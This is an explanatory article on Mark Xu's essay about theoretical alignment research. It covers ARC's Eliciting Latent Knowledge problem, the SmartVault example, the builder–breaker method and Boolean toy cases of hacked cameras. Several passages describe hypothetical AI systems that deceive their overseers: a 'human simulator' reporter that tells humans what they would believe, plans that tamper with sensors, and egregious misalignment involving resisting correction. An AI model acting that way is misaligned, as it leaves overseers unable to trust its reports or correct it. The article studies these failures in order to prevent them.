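# Mark Xu's "How to do theoretical research, a personal perspective"

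## ARC's problem and its method of proposals and counterexamples

*How to do theoretical research, a personal perspective* is an essay on the daily practice of theoretical research in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what their designers intend. Mark Xu posted it on 19 August 2022, while working at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit Paul Christiano founded in 2021. In this kind of research, the researcher proposes a way of training an AI system and reasons about how it could go wrong, without training anything. Xu credits most of the essay's content to conversations with Christiano, and warns at the start that it describes only one way of doing a particular type of research.

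Xu thinks theoretical research is much more like experimental science than like sitting in a room until a brilliant insight arrives, which is how many people imagine it. The theorist studies cases, builds up an intuition, turns it into a hypothesis and tries to break the hypothesis, but the cases are thought experiments and small worked examples instead of measurements. Christiano's blog post *My research methodology* (2021) had already described this loop as ARC practises it. So had *Eliciting latent knowledge* (December 2021), a long report by Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Xu, which ARC recommended as the clearest way to understand its problems and methodology. Xu complains that both texts tell the reader to propose solutions and generate counterexamples but give little detail about what a researcher does in between. The essay describes four kinds of work that happen there, which Xu calls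 modes, and takes its main examples from the problem in the report.

### The SmartVault

Eliciting latent knowledge, or ELK, is the problem of training a model to report honestly what it knows, including facts that its human overseers cannot check. Christiano and colleagues introduce it with the example of a diamond kept in the SmartVault, a building full of sensors and machinery. The building is too complicated for the diamond's owner to operate, so an AI system operates it. The system is built around a predictor, a model that takes the camera footage so far and a possible sequence of actions and predicts what the camera will show next. Humans judge the predicted videos, another model learns to imitate their judgments, and a search procedure picks the actions whose predicted video looks best.

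The search therefore selects plans by how their results look. A plan that swaps the diamond for a convincing fake, or feeds the camera a false picture, can earn the same rating as a plan that stops the thief. Christiano and colleagues don't want to rely on the owner installing more cameras, because a sophisticated enough plan might defeat all of them, and because an owner who keeps adding sensors to guard against the security system is already in a bad position.

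The missing information is in the predictor's internal calculation, which must reflect the tampering if the predictor correctly forecasts that the camera will go on showing a diamond after a theft. This is the sense in which the predictor "knows". If the owner could ask whether the diamond is still on the pedestal and get an answer based on that calculation, the owner could reject every plan where the answer is no, without understanding how the trick worked. So Christiano and colleagues add a second output to the model, the reporter, which shares the predictor's calculations and answers questions in ordinary language. The difficulty is how to train the reporter.

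### One round of the game

ARC treats the search for a training method as a game between a builder, who proposes a method, and a breaker, who describes how it might fail. One person can play both parts, and Christiano describes his own research as alternating between them. A round has five moves. The ELK report opens with a round on the baseline, the simplest strategy ARC could think of.

The builder proposes training the reporter on easy cases, because humans can't reliably label the cases that fool them. A weak AI would run the vault so clumsily that any tampering is obvious on video, and the reporter would be trained on questions about those scenes. The builder hopes the reporter will then also answer honestly about scenes where humans can't tell what happened. Christiano and colleagues find this plausible at first sight, because the predictor already represents what is going on, and the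 most natural way to answer a question may be to put that into words.

The breaker proposes a test case by specifying the two details that matter here, how the predictor works inside and how the humans arrive at their labels. The breaker supposes that the predictor and the humans each use a Bayes net, a diagram of variables joined by arrows in which the probability of each variable depends on the variables pointing to it. Once the known variables (the footage so far, the actions) are fixed, the net gives probabilities for all the others. The two nets have different variables. The human net might have one for the diamond's location, with values such as "inside the SmartVault" and "inside a robber's pack". The predictor's net might instead have a variable for each point in space, with the value being whatever occupies that point.

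The builder describes the reporter that training should produce. In this test case, that reporter loops over the points in space, finds the diamond, checks which of the human's options covers the diamond's position, and gives that option as its answer. Christiano and colleagues call this reporter the direct translator.

**The breaker describes a bad reporter that training could produce instead.** This reporter, the human simulator, uses almost none of what the predictor has worked out. It runs the human's own inference on the footage, the actions and the predicted video, and gives the answer a human would believe after seeing them.

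In training the two are indistinguishable, and a little notation makes the reason plain. Let $E$ be the set of easy situations $x$ with their questions $q$, let $h(x,q)$ be the human label, and let $\ell$ measure how far an answer is from the label. Training looks for a reporter $R$ with a low total loss:

$$L(R)=\sum_{(x,q)\in E}\ell\big(R(x,q),\,h(x,q)\big).$$

The human simulator matches $h$ everywhere because it only reproduces $h$. The direct translator also matches $h$ on $E$, because the builder chose $E$ so that the humans get every answer right, and presumably the predictor isn't fooled by scenes that humans find obvious. Both therefore reach the same loss, and they differ only outside $E$, where there are no labels. If the humans make even one mistake inside $E$, the human simulator copies it and gets a lower loss than the direct translator. Christiano and colleagues mostly set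 this problem aside, since they see several ways to reduce labelling errors and the equal loss is already a problem without them.

They say it is not obvious which of the two reporters gradient descent (the procedure that adjusts a network's weights to lower the loss) would find. That is enough for the breaker, but the breaker may not win with just any function that fits the data. For example, a reporter that answers correctly until 2022 and then says "banana" also has a perfect training score. The ELK report leaves such cases out because realistic regularization, meaning techniques that steer training away from needlessly odd solutions, would deal with them. The human simulator is harder to dismiss because people produced the labels by looking at videos and drawing conclusions, so a reporter that does the same is in some sense the correct model of where the labels came from. *Evaluation-Conditioned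 Training* (2026), a proposal for training language models under varying grades of oversight, still uses the names of these two reporters to introduce ELK.

**The builder may argue that the breaker's scenario is implausible.** The builder can ask for more details and look for a contradiction, or argue that training would favour the honest reporter. The ELK report gives no such argument against the baseline's counterexample, so the builder has to start again with a new strategy.

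Christiano gives an example from another round in which this last move worked for a while. The proposal was imitative generalization, which searches for a model of the world that humans can understand and use to make the predictions themselves. In Christiano's failure story, an AI predicted everything by simulating physics at the level of atoms. This story turned out to be inconsistent, because the simulation would have to include the computer running it. Christiano then changed the story to an AI whose concepts are merely lower-level than ours, or alien to us, and the same difficulty returned.

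### What the breaker has to show

The breaker must do more than describe a wrong answer, because a confused or badly informed model also gives wrong answers, and ELK concerns a model that has the right answer. Christiano and colleagues require the breaker to argue for three things.

The model must understand the question. Good evidence of this would be an ability to predict what humans would say about almost any hypothetical case involving the same words. Its answer must also be unambiguously wrong, which usually means that the question concerns something concrete and the case is a central one. Quickly swapping the diamond for a fake and running away with the real one is a central case of robbery. Replacing the diamond's atoms one at a time with other carbon atoms over many years is not, so the breaker can't win with that case. Finally, the model must know that its answer is wrong. The clearest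 sign is that it correctly predicts the observable consequences of an event while denying that the event took place.

The human simulator in the vault example meets all of these conditions. The predictor predicts that the camera will show a diamond because a fake will be there. It can also predict how people use phrases like "still in the room", and the reporter answers that the diamond is still in the room.

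Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that they have no formal definition of "know" for these tests and ultimately rely on human judgment. They defend this by pointing out that every approach they had examined failed in cases where nobody would argue about what the model knew. That seems right for rejecting proposals. Judgment would be a weaker basis for accepting one, but they expect the field to have made significant progress by the time anyone has a proposal whose failures are all debatable. They also let either player leave details vague, much as a mathematician leaves a proof informal, as long as the player can be more precise on request. A counterexample that fails when someone tries to make it precise is a warning that the players have trusted their intuitions too far.

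In the comments on *My research methodology*, Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, asked Christiano when a failure story is compelling enough to send the researcher back to look for a new algorithm. Christiano answered that a story is "basically plausible until proven implausible", which he called a pretty low bar, so the burden of proof is on the builder.

Taken literally, that rule would let the breaker win every round by saying that the algorithm didn't work and then something terrible happened. Christiano's remedy is to keep adding detail about what kind of model training produced, why it did well in training, and what leads it to do harm afterwards. Nobody can specify every parameter of a neural network, so Christiano accepts the story after a limited number of demands for detail. Shah replied that this takes a fair amount of intuition and doubted that he could apply the method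 himself. Christiano had already granted that it "involves discretion". Two careful people could therefore disagree about who won a round, which is awkward for a method meant to give theory the kind of feedback that experiments give elsewhere.

### Why aim at the worst case

Under ARC's rule, a single plausible failure is enough to reject a proposal, however unlikely that failure is. Christiano concedes that this sets a much higher standard and may make the task impossible, but argues that it makes the work easier in some respects.

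The main benefit is speed. Thinking of one story in which an algorithm fails is often easier than working out how it would behave in practice, and in the ELK report Christiano and colleagues claim that they can test many strategies on paper in the time it would take to implement one. The rule also lets researchers work on very simple cases, since an algorithm that should work everywhere should work there. And they don't have to forecast what future AI systems will look like or how soon they will arrive. ARC values this because it fears that a method that works for human-level AI might break down soon afterwards, with little warning and no time to develop another.

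Christiano guessed in 2021 that there was a 25–50% chance of finding an alignment strategy for which nobody could come up with a plausible story of egregious misalignment, his term for an AI strategically deceiving people and resisting correction. For the narrower problem of ELK, the ELK report gives his estimates as perhaps a 50% chance that a worst-case solution exists and a 25% chance of major progress within a year. Christiano attributes his optimism to "a soup of optimistic intuitions", including the observation that problems in theoretical computer science surprisingly often yield either a solution or a clear picture of why there isn't one, but he lists feasibility among his biggest concerns with the method. He also thought there was about a 50% chance that no big theoretical insights were coming and only empirical work would matter.

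A counterexample found under this rule has a limited meaning, which a distinction from Buck Shlegeris's *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment* (2021) helps explain. Shlegeris argues that people assume the worst for several different reasons and tend to confuse them. When an adversary is choosing, even a rare bad option is dangerous, because the adversary will look for it. Gradient descent is not an adversary, so the mere existence of bad models among those training might produce matters much less than how common they are. Cryptographers have another reason to assume that someone reads every message, even though usually nobody does: a scheme that is secure under that assumption will also be secure under milder conditions.

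ARC mostly reasons like a cryptographer. The human simulator shows that the baseline of training on easy questions isn't guaranteed to work, but not that it would usually go wrong.

### Are the imagined models too simple?

No real network will consist of one tidy Bayes net. A trained model will use rough heuristics, different methods for different situations, and algorithms nobody has thought of. Christiano and colleagues themselves ask why a failure in the artificial case of a single Bayes net should count against a training method.

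Part of their answer is that a predictor that reasons this way is logically and physically possible, so a worst-case method has to handle it. That will persuade only someone who already accepts the worst-case rules. The stronger part is that a messy predictor will probably do something like Bayesian inference among many other things, and nobody has explained why the mess would help. It would be odd for a training method to produce honest reporters for complicated minds and dishonest ones for simple minds. Christiano adds that he had not seen any alignment scheme that relies on complexity to work. The ELK report does allow that mess might change when a method starts to fail. As a caricature, a method that fails on a tidy Bayes net at $10^9$ parameters might not fail on a realistic system until $10^{12}$.

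This reply is a good enough reason to treat the simple case as a test that any solution should pass. It gives no reason to think that passing is sufficient. It also doesn't establish how often the bad reporter would appear in a real network, though there is now some experimental evidence on that.

Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, tested something fairly close to the baseline. They trained language models to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name Alice and to make systematic errors when it contained the name Bob. In the arithmetic version, for instance, a model given Bob's name accepts a sum whose first digit is one too high. They then fitted probes, simple linear classifiers that read a network's internal activations, on Alice's easiest questions and tested them on Bob's hardest. They scored the probes by AUROC,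 the probability that a probe ranks a randomly chosen true item above a false one, where 0.5 is chance. On average, a probe that followed Bob's errors scored 0.53 and one trained on the correct answers in Alice's prompts scored 0.87. The best method recovered 75% of the difference. The builder's hope was largely sound for these models, though the largest had 12 billion parameters and the experimenters could check the answers to every question.

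When training data fits two interpretations equally well, a probe can learn the wrong one. Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, found this in a game where a model should tell a secret bit to an ally and the opposite to a rival. Jayabahu fitted probes only on conversations with allies, where the true bit and the answer the game calls for are always the same, so the data cannot determine which of them a probe tracks. On conversations with rivals, where the two are opposites, the probe for one model (Gemma-2-9B) scored 0.006 as a detector of truth, almost perfectly backwards. For two other models, which had learned to give rivals the same answer whatever the bit, the probes scored 0.815 and 0.969. Probes fitted on both kinds of conversation scored 1.000 for all three models, so the truth could be decoded from each of them. The parallel with ELK is loose, because the prompt states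 the bit and the rival label is a prescribed answer, not a human's belief. But the logical structure is the one the breaker described, and the outcome depended on details that the training labels did not control.

The gap in difficulty between the easy and hard questions also seems to matter. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (2025) reports that, across six benchmarks and ten levels of difficulty, training language models on easy questions helped less on hard test questions as the gap widened. This is weaker evidence about honesty, because a model may simply be unable to answer a hard question.

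One commenter on *My research methodology* worried that solutions found on toy cases would fail in practice. Christiano replied that ARC was still a long way from having an algorithm that worked on all the toy cases, and that it was an open question how close such an algorithm would be to one that works in practice. He suspected it would have the right basic shape. Even then, he expected the practical work to exceed the theoretical work by orders of magnitude.

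## From real situations to toy cases

### What the theorist uses for data

In *How to do theoretical research, a personal perspective*, Xu compares theory to experiment but concedes that theory is harder, because theorists have more trouble getting good feedback from the real world. Xu still thinks they can get enough feedback to expect steady progress.

According to Xu, even pure mathematics roughly follows the same cycle of hypothesis and test, which he illustrates with a long passage by the mathematician Terence Tao. In Tao's account, people first solve a toy case of a major problem, then extend the method to a few more cases. Eventually they notice that the method relies on a property all these cases share. They conjecture that every case has it, find counterexamples, and work on the simplest one, often with a method from another field. After years of this, they have families of methods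 that cover all the known cases, and they have reduced the problem to one key conjecture. A new method then settles a special case of that conjecture, and the rest follows. Hershkowitz (2024), in *On How to Learn, Do and Write Theory*, presents the same steps in slides from Brown University, next to a recipe loosely credited to the physicist Murray Gell-Mann: write down the problem, think *real* hard, write down the solution.

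Unlike ARC, Tao's mathematicians start with a precisely stated problem, so they can agree on whether a method has solved a given case. Nobody had precisely stated what an honest reporter should do inside an arbitrary AI system, so Xu's loop starts with work that has no counterpart in Tao's list.

Some readers of *How to do theoretical research, a personal perspective* on the Effective Altruism Forum, where it was also posted, rejected its comparison of theoretical research with experiment. One commenter had written a thesis on whether machine guns helped insurgents more than the forces fighting them. Detailed enough data didn't exist, so the thesis had to rely mostly on argument, and the commenter thought the essay only told people to think until they found a way to test the problem empirically. Another replied that a theorist's data come from thought experiments, such as imagining how a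 general might use the guns. A third comment suggested that the essay applies mainly to mathematical kinds of theory. That seems right, because a thought experiment about a general depends on the judgment of whoever imagines it, whereas anyone can calculate the outputs of a small logical circuit, and those outputs can surprise the person who drew it.

### The four modes

Xu describes the goal in terms of a task T and a range of situations S. In ELK, T is getting honest answers from the model and S is every way it might work inside. The researcher tries to develop an intuition for how to do T in every situation S, until the intuition is so precise that the researcher can write down its rules as an algorithm. The work has four modes:

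1. Decide what you want to happen in real situations.
2. Translate those wishes into requirements for simple cases.
3. Write a general algorithm that does what you want in the simple cases.
4. Look for cases where the algorithm does something you don't want.

After a failure, the researcher goes back to the simple cases with sharper requirements and perhaps a tentative belief that a whole class of algorithms can't work. Xu presents the modes in order but says they all happen at once in practice, with varying emphasis.

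### Deciding what you want

In the first mode, the researcher solves the task by hand in many examples, asking each time what doing T would look like if the world were in situation S. For ELK, ARC began by asking what the reporter should do if the AI models the world as a low-level physics simulation, or as logical sentences with rules of inference. Xu adds stranger questions, such as what you would want if the predictor turned out to be Stockfish, a chess program.

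Xu recommends asking whether you can write pseudocode (an informal program) for the situation and its solution, because vague thinking often hides structure that the algorithm will need. Doing this led to what Xu calls a small breakthrough, an example based on the Game of Life, John Conway's grid of cells that are either alive or dead. At each step, a live cell survives if it has two or three live neighbours, a dead cell comes alive if it has exactly three, and every other cell dies or stays dead.

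Christiano and colleagues suppose that this grid is the whole physical world. Its human inhabitants see only the number of live cells in each 1000-by-1000 block. They explain the changing counts with a short list of objects. A "D", for example, has five cells and moves diagonally, an "A" has four and stays still, and "Active" is a catch-all for patterns that grow and shrink unpredictably. The predictor's model doesn't include these objects. It assigns a probability to every possible history of the grid, discards the histories that don't fit the observations, and rescales the remaining probabilities to add up to one.

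Suppose someone asks whether there is an object $k$ at place $\ell$ at time $t$. Write $P(\tau\mid o)$ for the predictor's probability of a history $\tau$ after observations $o$. The direct translator looks up the cell pattern that makes up the object and adds up the probability of all histories that contain it there:

$$\text{direct}=\sum_{\tau}P(\tau\mid o)\,\mathbf{1}\big[\tau\text{ has the cells of }k\text{ at }(\ell,t)\big].$$

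The human simulator instead works out what people would see in each history, and then how likely they would think the object was:

$$\text{simulator}=\sum_{\tau}P(\tau\mid o)\,P_{\text{human}}\big(k\text{ at }(\ell,t)\mid \text{what people see in }\tau\big).$$

If some other arrangement of cells gives the same counts as a D, the direct translator reports that there is no D, while the human simulator reports that there probably is one. It is clear what "really there" means because a D is just a pattern of cells, so ARC had at least one case in which it knew exactly what it wanted.

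Even so, the published pseudocode contains a mistake. The function for human inference starts from the predictor's prior beliefs, although the lines just above define a separate prior for humans. The intention is clear from the text, but nobody runs pseudocode, so only a careful reader will find such mistakes.

Other questions in this mode test whether the researcher is worrying about the right thing. One is whether you can tell a story in which a supposedly bad outcome does harm. Xu's example is a story in which sensor tampering ends with people being murdered, since a camera showing a false picture isn't a disaster in itself. Christiano and colleagues imagine AI systems building a factory too complicated for anyone to understand, which might be making tiny drones to kill everyone. The reverse question is what you would have to assume for a supposedly good outcome to lead to good results.

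It can also help to set part of the difficulty aside. ARC first focused on predictors that do inference in an unfamiliar model of the world, and put off predictors that contain further learning or goal-directed reasoning. Xu thinks a handful of very clear cases is enough to judge algorithms by, so the researcher doesn't need to know what should happen in every case. It is still often worth writing down roughly what one hopes will happen in the confusing ones.

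### Potshot algorithms

Real situations are usually too complicated for a researcher to check proposed algorithms against directly, even with a clear idea of what should happen in them. It is hard to think of an algorithm that handles everything at once, and just as hard to tell what a proposed one would do. For example, it is hard to predict the result of training a model to imitate human answers and hoping that it generalises well.

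Xu still recommends taking a few "potshots", or quick attempts at the full problem, because it may turn out to be easy. People often solve simple mathematical problems by manipulating symbols, without understanding what the proof means. A failed attempt also helps show where the difficulty lies, so Xu advises spelling out both the algorithm and its counterexample in full, even when the extra detail won't change the conclusion.

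Xu describes most of the proposals in the ELK report as potshots. ARC thought they had a real chance of working, but none did, and it learned from them, in part, that it had misjudged the problem. Christiano and colleagues had first thought the hard part was finding any training objective that favours the direct translator over the human simulator. By the end of the report, several of their techniques seemed to handle the simplest version of the human simulator counterexample, and they no longer knew whether there was one fundamental obstacle or only many technical ones.

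### Building a toy case

Once potshots look unlikely to succeed, the researcher moves to the second mode and carries the wishes from real situations over to toy cases simple enough to work through by hand. Xu wants every detail of a toy case specified, for instance by writing it as a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates.

Xu thinks being specific is generally the most important thing in research, and that it matters even more in theory because good feedback is scarce. Many people try to be concrete by choosing a real-world example, but real examples have complicated structure that nobody has stated. Xu would therefore replace "Suppose you have pictures, some of which are dogs" with strings of 1000 bits. Each string is made by drawing 1000 numbers from a multivariate Gaussian (a bell curve in many dimensions) with mean 0 and covariance matrix $\Sigma$, and keeping only the sign of each number.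 The matrix determines which bits tend to agree. A string is a "dog" if its first 50 bits are all 1.

With this definition, a researcher can calculate quantities such as the chance of a dog. If the bits were independent, that chance would be $2^{-50}$, or less than one in a thousand trillion, and a training set would almost certainly not contain one. So $\Sigma$ has to make the first 50 bits agree much more often than they would by chance, a requirement that is hard to notice when the example is described only in terms of pictures.

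### Two cameras and a diamond

The essay's example for ELK reduces the SmartVault to a few true-or-false variables. Let $d$ mean that the diamond is there, and let $h_x$ and $h_y$ mean that someone has hacked camera $x$ or camera $y$. A camera shows a diamond if there is one or if it has been hacked:

$$x=d\lor h_x,\qquad y=d\lor h_y.$$

The reporter has to use some formula in these variables to answer whether the diamond is there. Xu considers $d$ clearly a good direct translator and "$x$ AND $y$" clearly a bad one. With the bad one, the reporter answers yes whenever both cameras show a diamond, as a person watching the two screens would. Xu then asks whether "$d$ AND NOT $h_x$ AND NOT $h_y$" would also be acceptable, but doesn't answer.

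The truth table and the numbers below are not Xu's. The table follows from the definitions, and the probabilities are made up for illustration. By the distributive law,

$$x\land y=(d\lor h_x)\land(d\lor h_y)=d\lor(h_x\land h_y),$$

so "$x$ AND $y$" goes wrong only when the diamond is gone and both cameras are hacked.

| $d$ | $h_x$ | $h_y$ | $x$ | $y$ | $x\land y$ | $d\land\lnot h_x\land\lnot h_y$ |
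|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | **1 (wrong)** | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | **0 (differs)** |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | **0 (differs)** |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | **0 (differs)** |

The bad formula, "$x$ AND $y$", is wrong in one row of eight, and the doubtful one differs from $d$ in three. Suppose the diamond has a 10% chance of being gone and each hack has a 1% chance of happening, all independently. Then the bad formula is wrong with probability $0.1\times0.01\times0.01=0.00001$, and the doubtful one differs from $d$ with probability $0.9\times(1-0.99^2)\approx0.018$, about 1,800 times as often. The bad formula would therefore score higher on average accuracy, even though Xu rejects it.

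The averages are misleading because the SmartVault picks its plans by how good the predicted video looks. Such a search can find a plan that falls in the one row where "$x$ AND $y$" fails, however rare that row is otherwise. The doubtful formula is never true when the diamond is gone, so an owner who used it only to veto plans would reject some safe ones but never approve a theft. It still gives the wrong answer in three rows, because it seems to test whether the diamond is there and both cameras are accurate. Whether that is good enough depends on what the owner needs the answer for.

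The case also has about the right amount of detail. *Solve a simpler version of the problem* (2025), a post on a statistics blog, advises people who are stuck to set all the parameters to zero, or all but one, and solve what remains. That would remove the difficulty here, which appears only when both cameras can be hacked. With no hacks, both cameras report $d$, and with only one hack possible, "$x$ AND $y$" still equals $d$ in every row.

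### Making the case harder

Xu extends the example in several ways. One extension adds variables $o_x$ and $o_y$, which mean that something is blocking each camera, so that $x=(d\land\lnot o_x)\lor h_x$, and likewise for $y$. Now "$x$ AND $y$" can also be false when the diamond is present. It disagrees with $d$ in 11 of the 32 rows, including 7 where the diamond is present. Xu asks what the direct translator would be here. The formula $d$ still looks like the natural answer, since blocking a camera doesn't move the diamond.

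In another extension, a complicated circuit produces $d$, $h_x$ and $h_y$, so they need not be independent. For instance, a thief might hack both cameras exactly when taking the diamond. Then $h_x=h_y=\lnot d$, and both cameras always show a diamond. The doubtful formula now agrees with $d$ in every possible situation, because the three rows where they differ never occur. A researcher can't decide whether that formula is acceptable without knowing how the variables depend on each other.

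Xu also asks about hacks that are strongly correlated. In the extreme case a single hack $h$ fools both cameras:

$$x=d\lor h,\qquad y=d\lor h.$$

The second camera protects the owner only to the extent that it fails independently of the first. With the probabilities used above, two independent hacks deceive both cameras about a missing diamond with probability 0.00001. One shared hack does so with probability $0.1\times0.01=0.001$, a hundred times as often. Even a correlation of 0.1 between the two hacks raises the probability to about 0.00011, eleven times the independent figure.

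A worse problem for the reporter is that swapping $d$ and $h$ leaves both formulas unchanged. In the original case, $d$ was the only variable that affected both cameras. Now $h$ does too, and only its name marks $d$ as the diamond, so no rule based only on the formulas can pick the right variable. Xu responds by asking what structure the simplified model is missing.

The probabilities are one candidate, since in this example the diamond is usually there and hacks are rare. But a rule that picks the more common cause would choose wrongly in a vault where hacks are more common than diamonds. A more promising candidate is the diamond's other properties, which the toy case leaves out. For example, a diamond has weight, and a thief can sell it. A predictor that models the vault in detail would probably represent some of these properties separately from the hack.

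### When intuitions conflict

A researcher can have firm intuitions about individual toy cases that still contradict one another. Xu looks for contradictions by modelling one real situation in two ways and checking that both versions get the same answer. Logical equivalences provide ready-made pairs. By De Morgan's laws, "$a$ AND $b$" means the same as "NOT (NOT $a$ OR NOT $b$)", so a researcher who wants a certain result for the first circuit must want the same result for the second.

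The same test applies to what Xu calls local rules, which say how wishes about the parts of a case combine into a wish about the whole. Let $f(a)$ be what the researcher wants reported about $a$. Xu's example of a rule to conjecture is

$$f(a\land b)=f(a)\land f(b).$$

Suppose a cautious researcher accepts this, also accepts $f(\lnot a)=\lnot f(a)$, and decides that an OR gate should count as true only if both inputs do, so that $f(a\lor b)=f(a)\land f(b)$. Each rule might seem sensible alone. But applying them to the second version of the circuit gives

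$$f\big(\lnot(\lnot a\lor\lnot b)\big)=\lnot\big(\lnot f(a)\land\lnot f(b)\big)=f(a)\lor f(b).$$

If $f(a)$ is true and $f(b)$ is false, the researcher wants the circuit to give "no" when it is written one way and "yes" when it is written the other, so they must drop at least one of the rules. The ordinary rule for OR, $f(a\lor b)=f(a)\lor f(b)$, causes no such conflict.

Sometimes the conflict can't be repaired, and the researcher can prove that no algorithm solves the toy case. Xu then advises going back to the real situation and asking whether it still looks solvable. If it does, the toy case has left out something that makes the real one solvable. Xu compares this with NP-hard problems, for which nobody knows a method that is fast on every instance, although people often solve particular instances very quickly. Those instances must have some structure that the general problem lacks, and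 a researcher can try to find out what it is.

A toy case can also be too easy. Hershkowitz's example of simplifying a problem starts with the theorem that four colours are enough to colour the points of any planar graph (a network drawn without crossing lines) so that neighbouring points have different colours. The simplified version is the same claim about trees, which are networks without loops. Two colours are enough for any tree, so the simpler claim is true for a reason that doesn't carry over to all planar graphs.

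This advice could undermine ARC's rule that one plausible failure is enough to reject a proposal, because a researcher who likes an algorithm could dismiss every awkward toy case as missing some structure. Xu's question is a safeguard against this only if the researcher can name the structure and put it back. For the shared hack, the researcher would build a version in which the diamond has some effect that the hack doesn't, then check whether the two variables can now be told apart. The statistician Charles Geyer, quoted in the blog post *Toy problems*, gives a similar warning about teaching. He says readers will draw false conclusions from a toy problem unless someone takes great care to point out which of its features are like real applications and which are not.

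## Writing a general algorithm and finding where it fails

### From judged cases to one rule

In the third mode, the researcher looks for a single algorithm that gives the right answer in every toy case they have already judged, without a separate instruction for each. *How to do theoretical research, a personal perspective* suggests starting from the reasoning behind those judgments. The researcher asks how they knew what they wanted in one case, and whether they would want the same in a very similar case. If not, they ask what makes the two cases different, and whether they can describe a series of small changes that turns one into the other. When writing the algorithm down, the researcher often finds that what they wanted was ambiguous, so they revise it along with the algorithm.

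Xu gives no worked examples for this mode or the next, because they would need too much background. The rule below uses Xu's two cameras, $x=d\lor h_x$ and $y=d\lor h_y$, but the rule itself is not Xu's.

A researcher who wants the reporter to answer $d$ might explain that both cameras respond to the diamond, while each hack affects only one of them. That suggests a general rule: report the variable on which every camera depends. If $V(x)$ is the set of variables that camera $x$ depends on, the rule gives

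$$V(x)\cap V(y)=\{d,h_x\}\cap\{d,h_y\}=\{d\}.$$

The word "depends" is ambiguous. A camera should count as depending on a variable if changing that variable alone would change the picture in at least one situation. Equivalent formulas then always get the same answer. They might not if "depends" meant that the variable appears in the camera's formula. For example, $x$ can also be written as $(d\lor h_x)\land(h_y\lor\lnot h_y)$, which always has the same value because the second bracket is always true. But $h_y$ would then appear in both cameras' formulas, and the rule would report two variables instead of one.

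With this definition the rule also works when something can block a camera, since each obstruction affects only one camera. But a cruder rule, "report the variable that appears most often", also picks $d$ in both cases. Xu warns that complicated machine learning methods often do well only because a simple baseline such as linear regression does well. In the same way, a complicated algorithm may work only because it favours simple answers and all the examples happen to have them. The two camera cases therefore give no reason to prefer the shared-variable rule to the cruder one.

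### The property the rule relies on

Xu would next ask whether all the cases have some property P that the algorithm crucially relies on, and whether every other case has it too. Here P seems to be that the hacks are separate. If a single hack $h$ fools both cameras, the cameras share both $d$ and $h$, and the rule can't choose between $d$ and $h$.

A series of small changes shows where the rule and the researcher part company. Suppose $h$ always affects camera $x$, but reaches camera $y$ only when a switch $s$ is on:

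$$x=d\lor h,\qquad y=d\lor h_y\lor(h\land s).$$

The rule reports $d$ if the switch is always off, but both $d$ and $h$ if the switch can ever be on, even once in a million years. The researcher wants only $d$ in both cases, so they must be using something other than shared dependence to identify the diamond.

Xu also asks whether one toy case could represent two real situations that call for different answers. Suppose two cameras both show "$d$ OR $h$". $d$ could stand for a diamond and $h$ for a hack. But $d$ and $h$ could also each stand for a diamond on a different shelf of a two-shelf vault, in which case the right answer to "is there a diamond?" is "$d$ OR $h$". No rule that sees only the formulas can get both situations right.

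### Does a reliable intuition contain an algorithm?

Xu argues that if you can intuitively solve every case, your intuition "must be reliably executing some algorithm that solves every case". Your job, he says, is then to sharpen that intuition until you can extract the algorithm.

This is almost trivially true in one sense, because a complete list of cases and answers is itself an algorithm. But the theorist needs a procedure that is short enough to write down and also works on cases nobody has judged, which is harder to get. People recognise faces reliably, for example, but can't write down how they do it.

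The claim also assumes success on every case, but a researcher judges only a few. The camera case with obstructions has 32 rows. If someone decides the reporter's correct answer in five of them, there are $2^{27}$ (about 134 million) ways to fill in the other 27. Most would be absurd, and a preference for simple rules would eliminate them. But Xu has just warned that this preference may be the only thing solving the examples.

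The claim also doesn't guarantee that the intuition is consistent. Someone who wants different answers for two equivalent circuits is still following some process, but its output depends on how the circuit is written. An algorithm that faithfully copied that process would have the same contradiction. Xu expects researchers to revise their intuition substantially while writing an algorithm, so the final algorithm may not be one they were following at the start.

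The researcher may also use information the algorithm won't have, such as the name of the variable $d$ in the case where one hack fools both cameras.

The claim is therefore better as encouragement than as evidence that a usable algorithm is within reach. A researcher at ARC later described a case where this kind of extraction has not yet worked. The hope is that understanding why a model performs well should let people detect when it performs well for the wrong reasons. This sounds sensible in English, but nobody has turned it into a well-defined mathematical conjecture.

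### Turning a suspicion into an exact failure

In the fourth mode, the researcher looks for a case where the algorithm does something unwanted. When an algorithm seems "intuitively broken", Xu advises turning that feeling into a precise statement of what goes wrong instead of just discarding the algorithm. One method is to find a failure in a real situation and then build a simpler version of that situation that still breaks the algorithm.

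A vague complaint about the shared-variable rule might be that it relies too much on the cameras. Picturing a real vault can make this more exact. Both cameras might send their footage through one server, so that a single hack $h$ falsifies both feeds. They might share a power supply $p$ and go dark when it fails. Or one camera might watch the diamond while the other watches for an intruder, $e$, but both still use the same server. As before, the cases in this table are not Xu's.

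| Vault | Camera $x$ | Camera $y$ | What the rule reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate hacks | $d\lor h_x$ | $d\lor h_y$ | $d$ |
| Shared server | $d\lor h$ | $d\lor h$ | $d$ and $h$ |
| Shared power supply | $(d\land p)\lor h_x$ | $(d\land p)\lor h_y$ | $d$ and $p$ |
| Different views, shared server | $d\lor h$ | $e\lor h$ | $h$ |

The shared power supply shows that the first guess about P was incomplete, because the hacks are separate and the rule still fails. The vault with different views is worse, because the only answer the rule gives is the hack, so the reporter would indicate a diamond exactly when someone had hacked the cameras. Trusting the rule whenever it finds only one shared variable therefore doesn't fix the problem. The rule works only if the diamond is the only thing that affects every camera.

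The researcher can now go back to the third mode. Xu suggests three things to try when a rule fits only some of the cases. The first is to define the two types of case precisely and treat them as separate problems, which would help here only if the reporter could identify which type of vault it was in. The second is to look for reasoning common to both types. For example, the researcher may always have been identifying the diamond by its other effects, such as its weight. If neither works, Xu would return to the examples until the intuition gets sharper.

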